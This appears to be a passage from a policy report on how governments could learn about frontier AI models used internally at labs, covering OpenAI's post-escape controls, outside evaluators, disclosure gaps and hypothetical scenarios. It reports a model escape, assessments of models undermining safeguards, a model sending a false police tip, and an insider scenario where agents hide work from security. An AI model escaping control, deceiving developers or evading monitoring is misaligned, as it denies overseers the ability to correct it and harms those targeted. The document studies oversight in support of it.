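OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the fullest account of the company's controls. An article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), summarises it. After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It now trains frontier models in environments without live internet access, and a system called Control Room can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order.

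Once OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees may connect it to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's infrastructure. The company acknowledges that the risk rises at this point and relies more heavily on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. Officials have OpenAI's description of these controls, but no regular record of which models have these connections or how often the monitors raise an alert.

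Four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, have begun to examine some of this under agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to undermine safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, settling disputes and publishing results.

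Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reported that their access was narrower. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

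Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo's reports should still tell governments more about internal use at OpenAI than any current filing, but they will arrive after the assessment ends, and OpenAI is not obliged to renew it.

### Research and proposals on internal deployment

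Apollo Research's 2025 primer, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, was an early attempt to treat internal deployment as a subject for regulation. It concentrates on the danger that a developer might use a misaligned model for AI research, where the model could influence its successors, and the danger that a small group might gain great power from systems nobody outside knows about. The primer recommends that companies decide in advance who may use an internal system and for what, set up a body to oversee that use, and share selected information with governments.

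In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how current rules cover internal deployment. Assessments go out of date, regulators do not know when to look, and a company can describe a system it uses every day as "research", which many rules exempt. They also argue that internal deployment matters even if every released product is safe, because a company's internal choices determine which products exist later and how soon. METR found that Anthropic's internal models speed up work on the next ones, which supports this argument.

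Charnock and colleagues propose asking companies questions such as how many employees have access to a model. Most of the answers can go out of date within weeks, so a yearly report would be of limited use.

On 26 October 2026, DiMolfetta reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The group made the proposal while Jay Clayton's task force was deciding how the government would deal with developers. Such a requirement would fill the last gap in the list above.

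The value of a disclosure law would depend on what companies had to measure. Anthropic's 26 per cent, METR's 80 per cent and the staff's 12 times are different measures of AI's part in the same company's research. If developers could choose the measure, one that wanted little attention could report the lowest figure. The amount of computing used for automated research, which California's advisers want disclosed, would be easier to audit, but it would understate the effect of a few agents that made an important discovery using little computing.

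In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want the government and the public to see more of automated AI research. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they recommend transparency either way. Slowing AI would require this information. Hashim and colleagues describe one idea for controlling the pace, which is to limit the percentage of its computing that a company may spend on research and development. No state could enforce such a limit without knowing how the company divides its computing now.

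### Six months of internal use

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco trains a model in Texas from 1 February to 31 March 2027, using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer's staff use the model for research from 1 April to 30 September. The company sells other models in Europe but never plans to release this one. Nothing goes wrong and nobody talks to the press.

| Channel | What officials learn about the model | When |
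|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rules | Nothing | Never |
| California | A summary of any assessment the company made of the risks from using it | 30 June 2027, if the company files at the end of each quarter |
| New York | Nothing, though the register shows the company and its owners | Before the run |
| Illinois | Nothing during these months | The yearly audits start in 2028 |
| European Commission | On the narrow reading of the AI Act, at most a general description of future models in reports on released ones | At the next update of those reports |
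| China's regulator | Nothing | Never |
| CAISI and the NSA | Whatever the company offers | When the company chooses |
| UK AISI | Whatever the company offers, perhaps after American officials have seen it | When the company chooses |
| Permits, satellites and grid records | The size of the site, but not which model is there | Months or years before the run |
| Meetings | Whatever executives decide to mention | At any time |
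| Incident reports | Nothing, because nothing went wrong | Never |
| Employees | Nothing, because nobody speaks | Never |

The only filing about the model itself that American law requires is a summary, which reaches the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) three months after staff start using the model. Cal OES might not be able to send the summary on to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under a longer schedule, the company might file nothing about the model until after September.

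Under the federal rule Commerce proposed in 2024, a company that had decided on this run by December 2026 would have had to notify the government on 15 January, before training began. If the company had intended on 1 February to sell the model in Europe, it would have had to give notice there by 15 February, even if it later cancelled the release.

The voluntary review that President Trump ordered is timed by counting back from a model's release date, and this model has none. The company could still ask the NSA to look at the model. The Super Intelligence Force could ask about it in a meeting, but the Force's 120-day term is due to end in February 2027, about when the training run starts.

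An official could also read OpenAI's safety frameworks, but might need to know which of the two applies. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties and depends on compute thresholds in the law. The older Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. An internal model could be a serious concern under one framework and fall outside the other.

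Recent experience suggests that Washington might be most likely to hear of the model through voluntary disclosure. The public learned of Anthropic's July training run in November, between three and four months after it ended. If the company in this example allowed a similar review, officials might read about its model while staff were still using it.

### A few insiders using the model secretly

Suppose that on 1 June three senior people at the same company start using a version of the model without safeguards. They have it break into the email accounts of competitors and officials, and trade shares using what they find. They tell it to hide the work from the company's security team.

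The written reports would probably contain nothing about this. The employees who prepare the summary for California either don't know or work for the three. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out crimes that a person directs a model to commit. The law's clause on models that deceive their developer might apply, but someone at the company would first have to discover the deception and decide that it had materially increased catastrophic risk. The federal definition of a control incident would not cover these agents, because they would be following instructions.

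Testing would not expose the three either. CAISI might establish that the model can break into email accounts without learning that anyone is using it to do so. Satellite images and power meters would be no better, because at a company running 30,000 agents at once, a secret team of 300 would be 1 per cent of the total.

Outside assessors would be closer to the evidence but might be looking for something else. Apollo's work at OpenAI concerns whether models act against their developer's intentions, whereas in this example the models do what people at the top want. An assessor with access to monitoring records might still notice strange activity. If an employee explained it, the assessor might need the company's formal confirmation before publishing the explanation, and the three could be in a position to refuse.

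Officials would most likely hear from a victim, a market regulator that noticed the trades, or an employee who saw the model's logs. Hacking is a crime, so California's general whistleblower law would protect an employee who reported it with good reason. The FBI could then ask a judge for a warrant. A victim's report would be less useful at first, because the victim might not know whose agent had attacked it, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026.

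There is no date by which any government would have to know. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, even though nobody had tried to conceal it. If the three also controlled the monitoring, the scheme could continue beyond the six months.

Rules for internal use would make this harder. A company could require two people to approve any use of a model without safeguards, keep logs that executives cannot alter, and give an outside body a current list of who has access. The list would matter most, because a company's own controls are weakest against the people who run it. For example, OpenAI's 35-second shutdown still depends on someone giving the order.

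### Reasons for keeping these facts private

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat. He argued that this would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and that outsiders, including policymakers, struggle to get a strong sense of how fast AI is progressing.

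His argument is a good one against publication, but it is much weaker against telling a government in confidence, because a regulator does not build competing models. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full METR report. A subpoena would let officials see the redacted material once, but it would not give them the next quarter's figures.

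A government file would also attract spies, as the Commerce Department's planned survey would have. If officials kept only dates, sizes and headcounts, a thief would gain little, because none of these shows how to train a better model.

Officials might also misread what they received. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it saw more. A small government office working from a spreadsheet would probably do worse. This is a reason to give officials continuing access and staff who understand the work, and equally a reason not to rely on a company's own summary. METR found the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's February report because it could check the evidence behind the summary.

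Fist and colleagues warn against measures that put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others could misuse. Voluntary disclosure already puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic faced headlines about its speed after it let METR in, while a company that let nobody in avoided them. A duty that applied to every large developer would remove that disadvantage. Misuse is harder to prevent, because an access list that helps a regulator identify a rogue executive would also help a hostile administration choose which employees to pressure. Limiting who may see the list, and for what purpose, would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

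Some of the pressure for more openness comes from the companies. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. No government appears to require one at that stage. If a law required developers to write one and send it to a regulator, officials would learn of a training run while there was still time to ask questions about it.
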